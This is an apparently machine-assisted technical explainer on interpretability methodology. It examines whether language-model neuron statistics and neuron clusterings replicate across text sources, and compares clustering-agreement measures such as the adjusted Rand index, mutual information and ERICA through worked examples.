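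Different regions alone would not produce a pattern within each source. The team explains these patterns by local coherence, meaning that BERT places sentences with similar content close together, so the ten sentences farthest along a direction are often neighbours that share a topic, even if the direction itself has no meaning. A score for how closely the top ten resembled a group of nearest neighbours averaged 0.026 for directions with a pattern and 0.010 for those without. The difference was significant overall and within Quora and the novels, but not within either Wikipedia source. Unusual sentences also filled many of the top-ten places. On Quora, the 1% of sentences farthest from the others filled 48% of these places, and one question about a rap lyric was in the top ten for 56 neurons. Removing the farthest 10% of sentences did not eliminate the illusion.

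The last explanation is annotator error. The six annotators found between 0.56 and 1.6 patterns per direction, so some saw patterns far more readily than others. But random sentences rarely produced a pattern that both annotators accepted, so annotator error can explain only a small part of the effect.

The experiment is limited as evidence about clustering because it covers only the final layer, apart from an informal look at layers 2 and 7, and uses one summary per sentence instead of activations on individual tokens. The top ten sentences make up about 0.005% of the Wikipedia sample, so they are weak evidence about the mean, the firing rate or the correlations that clustering methods use.

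The team suggested repeating the analysis with other models and with individual tokens. No direct repetition on a newer model appears to have been published by late 2026, although later researchers have drawn on the team's advice. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (2025) cites the illusion as a reason to choose datasets carefully or confirm explanations on several of them. *NeuronScope* (2026) drops the assumption that each neuron has one meaning and presents a system for describing neurons that respond to several unrelated things. *Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers* (2024) argues that neurons tied to predicting one particular next word should behave more consistently. It reports in support that the top prompts for each such neuron came from at least two parts of The Pile, a large collection of text from many sources. Requiring only two parts is a lenient test, and the paper accepts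 that the illusion could still occur if a neuron reached its maximum only in ordinary prose.

### Words that become steadily more or less common

Bolukbasi and colleagues also ran a test that uses every sentence. For each neuron, they sorted a source's sentences by activation, divided them into five equal groups, and counted how often a given word occurred in each group. A neuron-word pair counts as steady if the word becomes more common with each successive group, or less common with each one. If the groups were in random order, 2 of the 120 possible orders, or 1.7%, would meet this condition. The team tested 915 words and other tokens that occurred at least 100 times in every source, for a total of about 700,000 pairs.

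In a single source, 23 to 30% of pairs were steady. In all four together, only 1.9% were. That looks like an almost complete failure to replicate, but even a strong pattern would shrink when it has to pass four tests in a row. A better comparison is with the number of pairs that would be steady in every source if the sources were unrelated. In the novels, 13.4% of pairs rise and 13.6% fall, and in QNLI 11.3% rise and 11.4% fall. If the two were independent, the share moving in the same direction in both would be

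$$0.134 \times 0.113 + 0.136 \times 0.114 \approx 0.031$$

The observed share is 5.9%, nearly twice as high. For all four sources, the same calculation gives about 0.06%, but the observed share is 1.6%. The remaining 0.3% of pairs are steady in all four sources but do not keep the same direction.

| Pair of sources | Same direction in both | Opposite directions | Expected for each if independent |
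|---|---|---|---|
| QNLI and Wikipedia | 10.7% | 0.2% | 3.4% |
| Novels and Wikipedia | 8.6% | 1.3% | 4.0% |
| Wikipedia and Quora | 8.1% | 1.7% | 4.1% |
| Novels and Quora | 7.8% | 1.4% | 3.8% |
| QNLI and Quora | 6.4% | 1.3% | 3.2% |
| Novels and QNLI | 5.9% | 1.5% | 3.1% |

Part of the excess could come from some words showing the pattern more readily than others. A word that occurs 100 times has about 20 occurrences per group, and random variation of four or five in each group easily breaks the order. Counts for a word that occurs 10,000 times are much smoother, so it will be steady more often in every source. Suppose half the words were steady for 50% of neurons and the other half for 4%, independently in each source. The average would be 27%, and squaring it would predict that 7.3% of pairs are steady in both of two sources, but the true share would be 12.6%. The measured words do differ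 widely. The double quotation mark is steady in all four sources for 125 neurons and "can" for 120, while the average word is steady for about 15.

Same-direction pairs are about four times as common as opposite ones, which readiness cannot explain. If readiness were the only cause, a word that rises with a neuron in the novels would be as likely to fall as to rise with it in QNLI. Some relations between neurons and words therefore carry over, but they need not be relations to particular words. If a neuron's activation follows sentence length, the counts of many common words would rise with it, because long sentences contain more of them in any source.

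QNLI and the Wikipedia sample both consist of Wikipedia text, so comparing them gives a rough ceiling on how many patterns should recur in a different source. Of the pairs that are steady in QNLI, 47% are steady in the same direction in the Wikipedia sample, 28% on Quora and 26% in the novels. Because more than half fail to recur even in text of nearly the same kind, much of the drop to 1.9% reflects how strict the test is, and only part of it reflects neurons behaving differently in different sources.

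### The neurons that rank highest

Researchers working with newer models have mostly compared which neurons rank highest on different kinds of text. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *RACE*, rank neurons by how consistently they contribute to their layer's output. Each neuron adds a vector to the token's list of numbers, and the layer's total addition is the sum of these vectors. If $a_j$ is the activation of neuron $j$, $v_j$ its output weights and $\hat{d}$ the direction of the total addition, scaled to length 1, the neuron's contribution on one token is

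$$e_j = a_j\,(v_j \cdot \hat{d})$$

The score is a conservative lower bound on the average of $e_j$ over all tokens, so a neuron that contributes strongly on a few tokens and little on the rest gets a low score. The margin for uncertainty is tiny because the method treats tokens as independent and the programming tasks alone supply 98,560 of them. The ranking is therefore close to a ranking by average contribution.

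The team selected the top 1% of neurons in each layer on mathematics problems, Python programming tasks and the general text collection WikiText-2. The three-way Jaccard index, which counts only neurons in all three sets as overlap, averaged 0.085 for feed-forward neurons (called MLP neurons in the paper) and 0.264 for attention neurons (the corresponding output channels of the attention step). Three random sets of the same size would have an index of about 0.00003. For sets of equal size, an index of 0.085 means that 12 to 22% of each set's neurons are in all three sets, and an index of 0.264 means that 35 to 52% are.

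Wang and colleagues suggest that attention channels serve more general purposes, while feed-forward neurons respond more narrowly. But their comparison does not isolate the effect of the text source, because they measured tokens the model generated itself for mathematics and programming, and existing text for WikiText-2. They also do not report the overlap between two samples from the same domain, so there is no upper reference point for the index of 0.085.

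Indirect evidence suggests that the selection of neurons carries over within a domain. In Qwen3-4B, the researchers switched off the top 1% of feed-forward neurons for one set of programming tasks, leaving out those that also ranked highly on WikiText-2. Accuracy on those tasks fell from 82% to 3%. It fell from 84% to 1% on a different set of programming tasks, but only from 94% to 85% on mathematics problems.

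Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries*, measured how much the top neurons overlap between two samples of the same kind of text, which provides the missing ceiling for mixture-of-experts models. These models divide each feed-forward layer into many small networks, called experts, and send each token to only a few of them. The researchers split each of nine groups of text, covering chat, mathematics, medicine, code and Chinese, into two sets of 64 documents, and scored neurons on each set by the total size of their contributions. The table gives the share of one set's top neurons that are also top neurons in the other, across six models.

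| Neurons selected in each layer | New documents, same group | Different groups | Expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top 1% | 51–68% | 8–13% | 1% |
| Top 6.25% | 58–74% | 15–24% | 6.25% |
| Top 12.5% | 63–76% | 22–31% | 12.5% |

At the 1% cut-off, between a third and a half of the top neurons change when the documents are swapped for new ones from the same group. Swapping them for documents from a different group raises that share by a further 42 to 55 percentage points, depending on the model. Both comparisons use sets of 64 documents, so sample size does not explain the difference.

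The groups differ in format as well as subject matter. When Zhou and colleagues compared open-ended and multiple-choice text on the same subject, the overlap averaged 35%, against 61 to 67% for new documents in the same format. The two formats also came from different datasets, so format may not be the only cause. Vocabulary seems to play a limited part. Tokens that occur in all groups account for some of the overlap between groups, but most of the gap between same-group and different-group overlap remained when the team looked only at those tokens. So a neuron's importance for a given token depends on the kind of text around it.

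A loose cut-off can make neurons look much more stable. *SelectInfer* (2026) selected the top 40% of neurons in Llama-3.2-3B by absolute activation and found an overlap of 68 to 72% between pairs of tasks, drawn from question answering, summarisation and translation. It concludes that a stable core of neurons works on every task. If the figures are shares of each set, chance alone would give 40%, so the overlap exceeds chance by 28 to 32 percentage points. A narrow selection can make neurons look much less stable. *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them* (2026) found no "hallucination neurons" that appeared on all three of its question sets.

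How much neuron statistics change also depends on layer depth and sample size. *Query-Adaptive Neuron Steering for LLMs* (2026) compared the 500 most active neurons across academic subjects at several depths. Overlap was high at layer 5, lower for dissimilar subjects at layers 15 and 25, and higher again at layer 35. A trend across layers, like the one in the invented table of twelve neurons, may therefore replicate at one depth and fail at another. *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale* (2026) matched neurons between two models on samples of a thousand to 100 million tokens, all from The Pile. The set of matched neurons became more stable as the samples grew, even though the text source didn't change.

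### Word order, script and single examples

Verma, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Multilingual Language Models Encode Script Over Linguistic Structure*, changed the order of words but kept the words themselves. They studied neurons that fire mainly on certain languages. If $f_{ik}$ is the firing rate of neuron $i$ on language $k$, with a threshold of zero, the neuron's selectivity is the entropy

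$$H_i = -\sum_k p_{ik}\log p_{ik}, \qquad p_{ik} = \frac{f_{ik}}{\sum_l f_{il}}$$

The entropy is zero if the neuron fires on only one language and highest if it fires equally often on all of them. The team dropped neurons that were not very active in any language and kept the 1% with the lowest entropy. They then shuffled the words within each sentence and repeated the selection.

In Llama-3.2-1B, the neurons selected from original and shuffled text had a moderate to high Jaccard index, often above 0.7 for languages with distinctive scripts, such as Thai and Korean. At 0.7, two sets of equal size share 82% of their members. Firing rates and entropies hardly changed, and the results were similar in larger models. Changing the script had a much greater effect. When the researchers wrote languages such as Hindi and Chinese in Latin letters, the index between the new and original selections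 was mostly below 0.3, although the sentences and word order were the same. The larger models could still translate much of the romanised text, so a failure to understand it does not explain the change.

For these neurons, firing rates seem to depend mainly on which tokens occur. Individual entries in the activation table can still change a lot while the averages stay about the same, because shuffling changes the context of nearly every word. The result may also not extend to other neurons. Verma's team selected neurons that respond to a particular language, and even a shuffled sentence is easy to recognise as Thai. A neuron that responds to the word after a comma is more likely to be affected by shuffling. Shuffled text also doesn't count as a new token set here, because it contains the same words as the original and so shares most of its sampling error.

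An older result seems to suggest the opposite. In *Sharing Matters*, Wang, Haddow and colleagues (2024) gave the model BLOOMZ-7B the same examples in ten languages. For each example, they used each neuron's activation on the last token to classify it as active in all ten languages, several, one or none. On a test of factual knowledge, almost no neuron kept its type across all examples, and fewer than 10% of the inactive neurons stayed inactive throughout. The team concluded that a neuron's type depends on the meaning of the input, whereas earlier work had treated it as fixed.

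The two results are compatible, because a neuron with a constant firing rate will still change type from example to example. Suppose a neuron has a 98% chance of being inactive in all ten languages on any one example. The chance that it is inactive in all ten on every one of 500 independent examples is $0.98^{500}$, or about 0.00004. These changes are a good reason not to label a neuron from a single token, but they do not show that averages over many tokens are unstable.

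### Why some statistics carry over better than others

Descriptions based on a neuron's top inputs are fragile because they rest on the few sentences in one source that activate it most. In *Investigating the Encoding of Words in BERT's Neurons using Feature Textualization*, Baeumel, Vijayakumar and colleagues (2023) searched for artificial inputs that would activate each of 924 neurons across BERT's 12 layers as strongly as possible. These inputs produced an average activation of 42.5, while the most activating real word produced 1.3, or about 3% as much. The researchers take this as evidence that words are a poor guide to what a neuron encodes. However, the artificial inputs resembled no real word, and a model that reads only text may never encounter anything like them. Even so, the gap shows that the strongest activation in a text source is a property of that source and not the top of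 the neuron's range.

Selecting a top percentage uses all the tokens, but a small change in score can move a neuron near the cut-off into or out of the top set. If neurons' scores on two token sets are normally distributed with a correlation of 0.9, the two top sets will share only about 54% of their members at a cut-off of 1%, and about 71% at 12.5%. Both figures fall within the ranges that Zhou's team found for new documents from the same group. Real scores are not normally distributed, so this is only an illustration, but it shows that overlap can be as low as 50 to 60% even when scores are very stable. Researchers who plan to cluster neurons by their statistics should measure the correlation between those statistics across token sets, because overlap between top sets understates how well they carry over.

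Means and firing rates use every token equally. They can still change greatly between sources, because some neurons respond to a whole kind of text, as the medical neuron does. *Decomposing Attention To Find Context-Sensitive Neurons* (2025) describes others for astronomy, religious writing, British English and code. If a source $A$ contains a share $p_c(A)$ of each kind of text $c$, and neuron $i$ has a mean activation of $\mu_{ic}(A)$ on that kind, the difference between two sources is

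$$\mu_i(A)-\mu_i(B) = \sum_c \bigl[p_c(A)-p_c(B)\bigr]\mu_{ic}(A) + \sum_c p_c(B)\bigl[\mu_{ic}(A)-\mu_{ic}(B)\bigr]$$

The first sum comes from the mix of texts, and the second from the neuron responding differently to the same kind of text. Firing rates divide up in the same way. For example, a neuron that fires on 80% of tokens in code and 1% elsewhere has a firing rate of about 5% in a source with 5% code and about 40% in a source that is half code, even though it responds to each kind of text identically in both. A researcher who can label the documents by kind can remove the first sum by giving both sources the same mix, which leaves only the second.

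Correlations between neurons, which many clustering methods use, depend on the mix as well. Take two neurons that both have a mean activation of 1 on code and 0 on prose, and that otherwise vary independently with a variance of 0.25. In a source with a share $q$ of code, their correlation is

$$\rho = \frac{q(1-q)}{q(1-q)+0.25}$$

The correlation between the two neurons is 0.50 when half the source is code, 0.16 when 5% is code, and zero when the source is all code or all prose. A method that groups neurons by correlation could therefore put these two in the same cluster on a mixed source and in different clusters on Wikipedia, even though neither neuron's response to code or to prose has changed.

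## Measuring whether two clusterings agree

After re-clustering the neurons on set B, a researcher needs to measure how similar the two clusterings are. As Fränti (2026) points out in *How to evaluate clustering with ground truth?*, a cluster's number is arbitrary, so comparing cluster numbers does not work. Suppose the twelve invented neurons also form three clusters of four on set B, but neurons 8 and 9 have swapped clusters. The method may number the new clusters in a different order, so that neurons 1–4 form cluster 3, neurons 5, 6, 7 and 9 form cluster 1, and neurons 8, 10, 11 and 12 form cluster 2. Only neuron 8 then has the same cluster number on both sets, even though it is one of the two neurons that moved.

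A cross-table solves this by counting shared neurons instead of comparing cluster numbers. Each row is a cluster from set A, each column is a cluster from set B, and each cell holds the number of neurons in both.

| | B: cluster 3 | B: cluster 1 | B: cluster 2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: cluster 1 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| A: cluster 2 | 0 | 3 | 1 | 4 |
| A: cluster 3 | 0 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| Total | 4 | 4 | 4 | 12 |

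All the scores below can be calculated from this table. Renumbering the clusters only reorders its rows or columns, which doesn't change any of the scores.

### Counting pairs of neurons

The Rand index is the share of neuron pairs that the two clusterings treat alike, either by putting both neurons in one cluster or by separating them. A group of $n$ neurons contains $\binom{n}{2} = n(n-1)/2$ pairs, so the twelve neurons form $P = 66$. Each cluster of four contains 6 pairs, which means that set A puts $P_A = 18$ pairs together and set B also puts $P_B = 18$ together. The pairs together on both sets come from the cells of the table. The cell with 4 neurons gives 6, the two cells with 3 give 3 each, and the cells with 1 give none, so $P_{AB} = 12$. That leaves $66 - 18 - 18 + 12 = 42$ pairs that are apart on both sets, and

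$$\mathrm{RI} = \frac{P_{AB} + (P - P_A - P_B + P_{AB})}{P} = \frac{12 + 42}{66} = 0.82$$

Most of this agreement comes from pairs that are in different clusters on both sets, which is weak evidence that the clusters match. Warrens and van der Hoef (2019), in *Understanding partition comparison indices based on counting object pairs*, show that such pairs usually dominate the Rand index and keep it between 0.70 and 1 even when agreement is poor. For example, two unrelated clusterings of many neurons into ten equal clusters would put about 1% of pairs together in both and 81% apart in both, for a Rand index of 0.82. The Rand index is the only index that Fränti's review advises against using at all.

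The adjusted Rand index subtracts the agreement expected by chance. If the cluster sizes stay fixed but the neurons are shuffled at random, the expected number of pairs together on both sets is $P_A P_B / P = 18 \times 18 / 66 = 4.91$. The index is the observed excess over this number, divided by the largest possible excess:

$$\mathrm{ARI} = \frac{P_{AB} - P_A P_B / P}{\tfrac{1}{2}(P_A + P_B) - P_A P_B / P} = \frac{12 - 4.91}{18 - 4.91} = 0.54$$

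The index is 1 for identical clusterings and 0 on average for random ones. It can be negative when two clusterings agree less than chance would predict, as *Resampled Mutual Information for Clustering and Community Detection* (2024) notes, although Wycik and colleagues' description of CARVE gives the range as 0 to 1.

The adjusted score depends on how chance is defined. *The Impact of Random Models on Clustering Similarity* (2017) describes two alternatives to shuffling with fixed cluster sizes. One draws from all clusterings with the same number of clusters, and the other from all possible clusterings. For the twelve neurons, the adjusted score would be 0.59 under the first and 0.33 under the second. K-means fixes the number of clusters but not their sizes, so the first alternative suits it better than the standard formula does. Most software uses fixed sizes, however, so an analyst who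 uses an alternative should report the formula along with the score.

### Unequal clusters and mutual information

Large clusters dominate scores based on pairs, because the number of pairs grows roughly with the square of cluster size. Warrens and van der Hoef illustrate this with 56 objects in two clusters of 20 and two of 8. A cluster of 20 contains 190 pairs, and a cluster of 8 only 28. If a second clustering reproduces the large clusters exactly but mixes the small ones evenly, the adjusted Rand index is 0.90. If it reproduces the small clusters exactly but mixes the large ones evenly, the index is 0.36. A researcher whose claim concerns a small group, such as a few neurons that respond to rare words, could therefore get a high score even though the second clustering did not reproduce that group.

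Mutual information gives small clusters more weight. It measures how much a neuron's cluster on one set reveals about its cluster on the other. If $p_{ij}$ is the share of neurons in a cell of the cross-table, and $p_i$ and $q_j$ are the shares in its row and column,

$$I = \sum_{i,j} p_{ij} \ln \frac{p_{ij}}{p_i\, q_j}$$

For the twelve neurons, $I$ is 0.724. Random clusterings of the same sizes would average 0.233, and identical ones would score $\ln 3$, or 1.099. The adjusted mutual information corrects for chance in the same way as the adjusted Rand index:

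$$\mathrm{AMI} = \frac{0.724 - 0.233}{1.099 - 0.233} = 0.57$$

Gates (2025), in *Unifying Information-Theoretic and Pair-Counting Clustering Similarity*, explains the extra weight. When two clusterings are close to unrelated,

$$I \approx \frac{1}{2}\sum_{i,j} \frac{(p_{ij} - p_i q_j)^2}{p_i q_j}$$

The numerator is the squared difference between a cell's actual and expected shares, and the denominator is the expected share. The expected share is 0.25% for two clusters that each hold 5% of the neurons and 16% for two that each hold 40%, so the same difference counts 64 times as much in the smaller cell. In Warrens and van der Hoef's two examples, the adjusted mutual information would be about 0.83 and 0.59, a much narrower gap than the one between 0.90 and 0.36.

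*Adjusting for Chance Clustering Comparison Measures* (Romano, Vinh and colleagues, 2015) recommends the adjusted Rand index when the reference clustering has large clusters of equal size, and the adjusted mutual information when sizes are uneven and some clusters are small, as is often the case with neuron clusters. Both measures give a single score, so neither identifies which clusters changed.

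### Matching cluster to cluster

The minimal matching distance is the smallest share of neurons that disagree after the best possible renumbering. von Luxburg (2010), in *Clustering stability*, defines it for $n$ objects as

$$d = \min_{\pi} \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}\left[A(i) \neq \pi(B(i))\right]$$

where $A(i)$ and $B(i)$ are the cluster numbers of object $i$ and $\pi$ is a renumbering. Three clusters allow six renumberings. The best one matches the diagonal of the cross-table, $4 + 3 + 3 = 10$ neurons, and the others match 6, 3, 3, 1 and 1. The distance is therefore 2/12, or 0.17. With many clusters there are too many renumberings to try, but the Hungarian algorithm, also called Kuhn-Munkres, finds the best one efficiently.

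The distance is easy to understand because it is a share of neurons, but it isn't corrected for chance. With three clusters of four on both sets, some renumbering always matches at least five of the twelve neurons, so the distance can't exceed 7/12. Von Luxburg also warns that instability grows with the number of clusters, even in data with no clusters at all. A distance of 0.17 is therefore more impressive with twenty clusters than with two.

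To find out what happened to each cluster, the analyst can compare it with its best match on the other set using the Jaccard index:

$$J_i = \max_j \frac{|A_i \cap B_j|}{|A_i \cup B_j|}$$

Cluster 1 scores $4/4 = 1.0$. Cluster 2 shares three neurons with its best match, and together the two contain five, so it scores $3/5 = 0.6$. Cluster 3 also scores 0.6. The shallow neurons in cluster 1 form exactly the same group in both clusterings, and the only change is an exchange of neurons between the middle and deep clusters. The adjusted Rand index of 0.54 doesn't show which clusters changed.

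The overall scores can be almost the same even when no cluster keeps exactly the same neurons. Suppose neuron 4 joins cluster 2 and neuron 8 joins cluster 3. The rows of the cross-table then become (3, 1, 0), (0, 3, 1) and (0, 0, 4).

| Score | Neurons 8 and 9 swap | Neurons 4 and 8 each move up a cluster |
|---|---|---|
| Rand index | 0.82 | 0.80 |
| Adjusted Rand index | 0.54 | 0.51 |
| Adjusted mutual information | 0.57 | 0.55 |
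| Minimal matching distance | 2/12 | 2/12 |
| Jaccard index of clusters 1, 2 and 3 | 1.0, 0.6, 0.6 | 0.75, 0.6, 0.8 |

Only the last row distinguishes a result in which one cluster is intact from one in which every cluster has changed. But when a cluster of four is compared with three other clusters of four, its best Jaccard score can only be 1, 0.6 or 0.33. Even a random clustering scores at least 0.33, because at least two of the four neurons must fall in the same cluster. Two clusters can also have the same best match, so that both appear to have survived when they have merged.

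### When the numbers of clusters differ

Mergers are common if the method chooses the number of clusters separately on each set. Suppose clustering on set B leaves cluster 1 intact but merges clusters 2 and 3 into one cluster of eight neurons. Fränti distinguishes mapping, which lets several clusters share a match, from pairing, which allows each cluster only one partner. If the analyst maps A's clusters to B's, all twelve neurons match and the agreement looks perfect. With pairing, one of A's clusters has no partner, and only eight neurons match. Mapping in both directions also reveals the merger, because B's large cluster can match only one of A's.

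The adjusted Rand index is similar for this merger (0.52) and the swap (0.54), but swapping neurons suggests that the boundary between the clusters is uncertain, whereas a clean merger suggests that set B does not distinguish the clusters at all. We can tell the two cases apart by calculating the share of pairs together in A that are also together in B, $P_{AB}/P_A$, and the share of pairs together in B that are also together in A, $P_{AB}/P_B$. Both shares are 0.67 for the swap, while for the merger they are 1.0 and 0.53.

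Warrens and van der Hoef calculate these shares for 336 proteins from the bacterium *E. coli*, which biologists had sorted into eight classes and k-means into four clusters. The clusters kept together 88% of the pairs from the same class, but only 75% of the pairs in the same cluster belonged to the same class, as one would expect when classes are merged. The adjusted Rand index was 0.73. K-means split both of the classes that had only two proteins, but this had almost no effect on the score. All five members of another small class stayed together, but in a cluster of 25. That class would score 1 on a measure of whether its members stayed together but only 0.2 on the Jaccard index.

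### Carrying clusters to new tokens

When the clustered items are tokens, each token in set B gets two labels, one from the nearest centroid of A's clusters and one from re-clustering B. The cross-table and the scores compare these two labels. K-means also assigned the original tokens to their nearest centroids, so carrying labels over this way adds no new source of disagreement.

Hierarchical clustering has no such rule, so Masoero and colleagues give each new object the label of its nearest neighbour in the original data. One can also train a classifier on A's tokens and cluster labels, then use it to predict labels for B.

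*reval* (Landi, Mandelli and Lombardo, 2020) is a Python package that uses classifiers in this way. It clusters a training set and a validation set separately, trains a classifier on the training set's cluster labels, and uses it to predict labels for the validation set. It then renumbers the validation clusters to match the predictions as closely as possible and counts the remaining disagreements. This error tends to grow with the number of clusters, so the package divides it by the average error after training on randomly shuffled labels.

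Von Luxburg cautions that the bias a classifier introduces is not obvious. A random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees, may place the boundary between two k-means clusters slightly differently than k-means does. Tokens near the boundary would then count as disagreements even if the clusters on both sets were identical. The classifier may also be too weak. Wycik and colleagues found that CARVE's classifier-based score degraded as the number of variables grew, because a forest of 100 trees could not capture enough of the structure, while its score from re-clustering overlapping subsamples did not degrade. An activation table can have thousands of neurons as variables, so a low score may come from a weak classifier rather than unstable clusters. Testing the classifier on new tokens from set A, labelled by nearest centroid, would show how many errors it makes when the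 clusters have not changed.

### Prediction strength and the direction of the test

Prediction strength, which Tibshirani and Walther introduced in 2005, asks whether A's clusters keep B's clusters together. The researcher clusters both token sets, labels B's tokens with A's clusters, and takes each of B's own clusters in turn. For every pair of tokens in that cluster, the researcher checks whether A's labels also put the two together. If cluster $j$ on set B has $m_j$ tokens and $A(t)$ is the label of token $t$ under A's clusters, the prediction strength is

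$$\mathrm{ps} = \min_{j}\; \frac{1}{m_j(m_j - 1)} \sum_{t \neq u \,\in\, B_j} \mathbf{1}\left[A(t) = A(u)\right]$$

Suppose the cross-table describes twelve tokens from set B, with rows for the labels carried over from A and columns for B's own clusters. In the first column, all six pairs of tokens are in the same row, but in each of the other two columns only three of the six pairs are. The shares are 1.0, 0.5 and 0.5, and the prediction strength is the lowest, 0.5.

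Taking the minimum prevents large clusters from hiding a bad small one, but it also lets a single poor cluster determine the result. Masoero and colleagues found that prediction strength tended to favour fewer clusters, even when this did not give a better clustering, and they advise looking at all the shares. Another weakness is that prediction strength is a perfect 1.0 if A's clusters put every token in B into one group, because every pair then stays together. For example, clusters from Wikipedia that put all computer code into one group would pass the test on code.

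Masoero and colleagues' own method avoids this. They compare the carried-over labels with the labels from re-clustering B, using the adjusted Rand index or the adjusted mutual information. Both scores are zero if A's labels put everything in one group. To estimate the uncertainty, they draw bootstrap samples from both datasets and repeat the whole calculation, typically 100 times. For tokens, the bootstrap should resample whole documents.

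The score can depend on which set's clusters are applied to the other set's tokens. Suppose tokens are clustered by the activation of a single neuron, with two clusters on each set. On set A, half the tokens have activations near 0 and half near 10, so the boundary is at 5. On set B, half are near 0 and half near 4, so the boundary is at 2. A's boundary puts all of B's tokens in one cluster, which gives an adjusted Rand index of 0 against B's own clusters. B's boundary divides A's tokens exactly as A's own does, which gives an index of 1. The first score measures whether A's clusters describe B, and the second measures whether B's clusters describe A. Their average, 0.5, doesn't describe the result in either direction.

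Masoero and colleagues found similar scores in both directions on three breast cancer datasets of 198 to 344 tumours each. But those datasets all recorded the same kind of tissue, and two text sources may differ much more. The scores depended heavily on the clustering method and the number of clusters.

They also score single objects. For each object, they reduce each clustering to two groups, the objects in that object's cluster and all others, and calculate the adjusted Rand index between the two divisions. In the twelve-neuron example with the swap, neuron 1 scores 1.0, neuron 5 scores 0.39 and neuron 8 scores −0.09, because none of the other neurons in neuron 8's old cluster are in its new one. A cluster's score is the average of its members' scores. In the cancer data, the basal-like subtype was the most reproducible, and the two luminal subtypes were the least.

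### ERICA and the neurons that change cluster

Comparing two sets once shows that neuron 8 moved, but not whether it was likely to move anyway. Sorooshyari, Rivas and Tibshirani (2026) address this in *ERICA* by recording which cluster each object is assigned to over many repetitions. They first cluster the whole dataset to get reference clusters. They then cluster a random 80% of the objects, match each new centroid to the nearest reference centroid, and assign the remaining 20% to the new clusters. They repeat this 200 times.

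The results go into an assignment matrix with one row per object and one column per cluster. Each entry $N_{ik}$ counts how often the method assigned object $i$ to cluster $k$ while the object was left out of the clustering. The share for the object's most frequent cluster is

$$c_i = \frac{\max_k N_{ik}}{\sum_k N_{ik}}$$

The cluster-level index is the average of $c_i$ over the objects assigned most often to that cluster. The ERICA statistic is the average of this index over the clusters. The remaining shares show which other clusters the objects were assigned to, and therefore which clusters are hard to tell apart.

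The authors use $1/K$ as a baseline because objects assigned at random to $K$ clusters would each have an average share of $1/K$ in every cluster. The real baseline is higher because $c_i$ is based on the largest of several noisy counts. With 200 repetitions, each object is left out about 40 times, and random assignment to four clusters would give an average $c_i$ of about 0.33, not 0.25. The baseline is even higher for objects left out only a few times. In the paper's small worked example, one point is left out only once, so its share is 1.

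Sorooshyari and colleagues applied ERICA to the three breast cancer datasets that Masoero's team had used. They compared k-means with hierarchical clustering, using either Ward linkage or single linkage, which merges clusters based on their closest members. The table gives the number of clusters that ERICA selected with all 22,283 genes, followed by the ERICA statistic.

| Dataset | k-means | Ward linkage | Single linkage |
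|---|---|---|---|
| Mainz | 2 (0.75) | 6 (0.64) | 2 (0.91) |
| Transbig | 2 (0.88) | 7 (0.60) | 7 (0.68) |
| VDX | 5 (0.54) | 2 (0.87) | 6 (0.69) |

Earlier research had established four subtypes of breast cancer, but none of the nine analyses selected four. On VDX, k-means with four clusters gave cluster-level indices between 0.39 and 0.49, not far above the 0.33 expected from random assignment. The authors conclude that the results support two subtypes on a cautious reading and six or seven on a more exploratory one.

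The low indices are better evidence than the numbers of clusters ERICA selected. ERICA selects the largest number of clusters at which the statistic has not fallen from the previous number, so a small random rise at six or seven clusters is enough to make it select a number that high. With only three genes, it selected six to eight clusters in eight of nine analyses. Masoero and colleagues also used three genes from these datasets, but found the highest agreement with three clusters. CARVE's rule is more conservative and selects the largest number of clusters whose score is within one standard error of the best.

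To use ERICA on neurons, a researcher should resample documents instead of neurons, as in the adapted version of Smolkin and Ghosh's test, then match the new clusters to the reference with a cross-table and count how often each neuron falls in each cluster. Suppose that over 200 subsets of set A, neurons 5, 6 and 7 are each in cluster 2 at least 190 times, while neuron 8 is there 110 times and in cluster 3 the other 90 times. Neuron 8 is on the boundary between the two clusters, so its move to cluster 3 on set B is unsurprising. If it had been in cluster 2 in 198 of the 200 subsets, the same move would suggest that set B's text differs in a way that affects this neuron.

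CARVE does something similar with pairs of objects. Its consensus matrix records how often each pair ends up in the same cluster, so clusters do not have to be matched between repetitions. But for a model with 98,304 neurons, that matrix has almost ten billion entries, whereas an assignment matrix with ten clusters has about a million.

### No universal pass mark

Fränti finds that the usual indices give no basis for deciding whether a score of 0.90 is sufficient or one should aim for 0.99. In one of his examples, k-means misplaced 18 of 100 clusters, yet the normalized mutual information, which runs from 0 to 1 without correcting for chance, was 0.96. He recommends the centroid index, which counts the clusters that have no counterpart in the other clustering. A version based on shared members works for neuron clusters, whose centroids have different coordinates on two token sets. But it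 does not change when members move between clusters that keep their counterparts, so the swap of neurons 8 and 9 would give a perfect result.

A clustering can also score high with the wrong number of clusters. On a dataset of bone-marrow cells, one clustering that CARVE selected had an adjusted Rand index of 0.84 against the labels that biologists had assigned by hand. It contained ten clusters, but the labels distinguished 14 cell populations, so at least four populations had no cluster of their own.

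A fixed threshold also works differently for small and large analyses. If one of the twelve neurons changes cluster, the adjusted Rand index falls from 1 to 0.74, which would fail a threshold of 0.8. A table of 1,200 neurons with the same proportions as the one with the swap would have an index of 0.62 instead of 0.54, although the same share of neurons moved.

An agreement score is easier to judge against other scores from the same neurons and the same method. The low reference point is the method's agreement on null data, which is artificial data without real clusters. The high reference points are the agreement between two runs of k-means on set A from different starting centroids, and the agreement between clusterings of two halves of A's documents. If two runs on the same tokens agree only at 0.60, then 0.54 on new tokens is about as good as this method can do, and the instability comes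 mostly from the method. If the two runs agree perfectly and the two halves agree at 0.90, the drop to 0.54 is much more likely to come from a difference between the token sets.

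## Why clusters can repeat without being real groups

Clusters can repeat on new tokens even if the neurons don't fall into separate groups with few neurons in between. Suppose the clusters from set B match those from set A with an adjusted Rand index of 0.90, about as high as the agreement between two halves of set A. This shows only that the method produced similar clusters twice. It may have made the same mistake both times, or cut a continuous range at the same points. The clusters may also reflect a lasting but uninteresting difference between neurons, such as how often they fire.

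### The same wrong division on every sample

Theoretical work usually measures disagreement. Let $S_n$ and $S'_n$ be independent samples of $n$ objects from the same source, $C_K$ the method's division into $K$ clusters, and $d$ a distance between clusterings, such as the minimal matching distance. Von Luxburg defines instability as the expected distance:

$$\mathrm{Instab}(K,n) = \mathbb{E}\bigl[d\bigl(C_K(S_n),\, C_K(S'_n)\bigr)\bigr]$$

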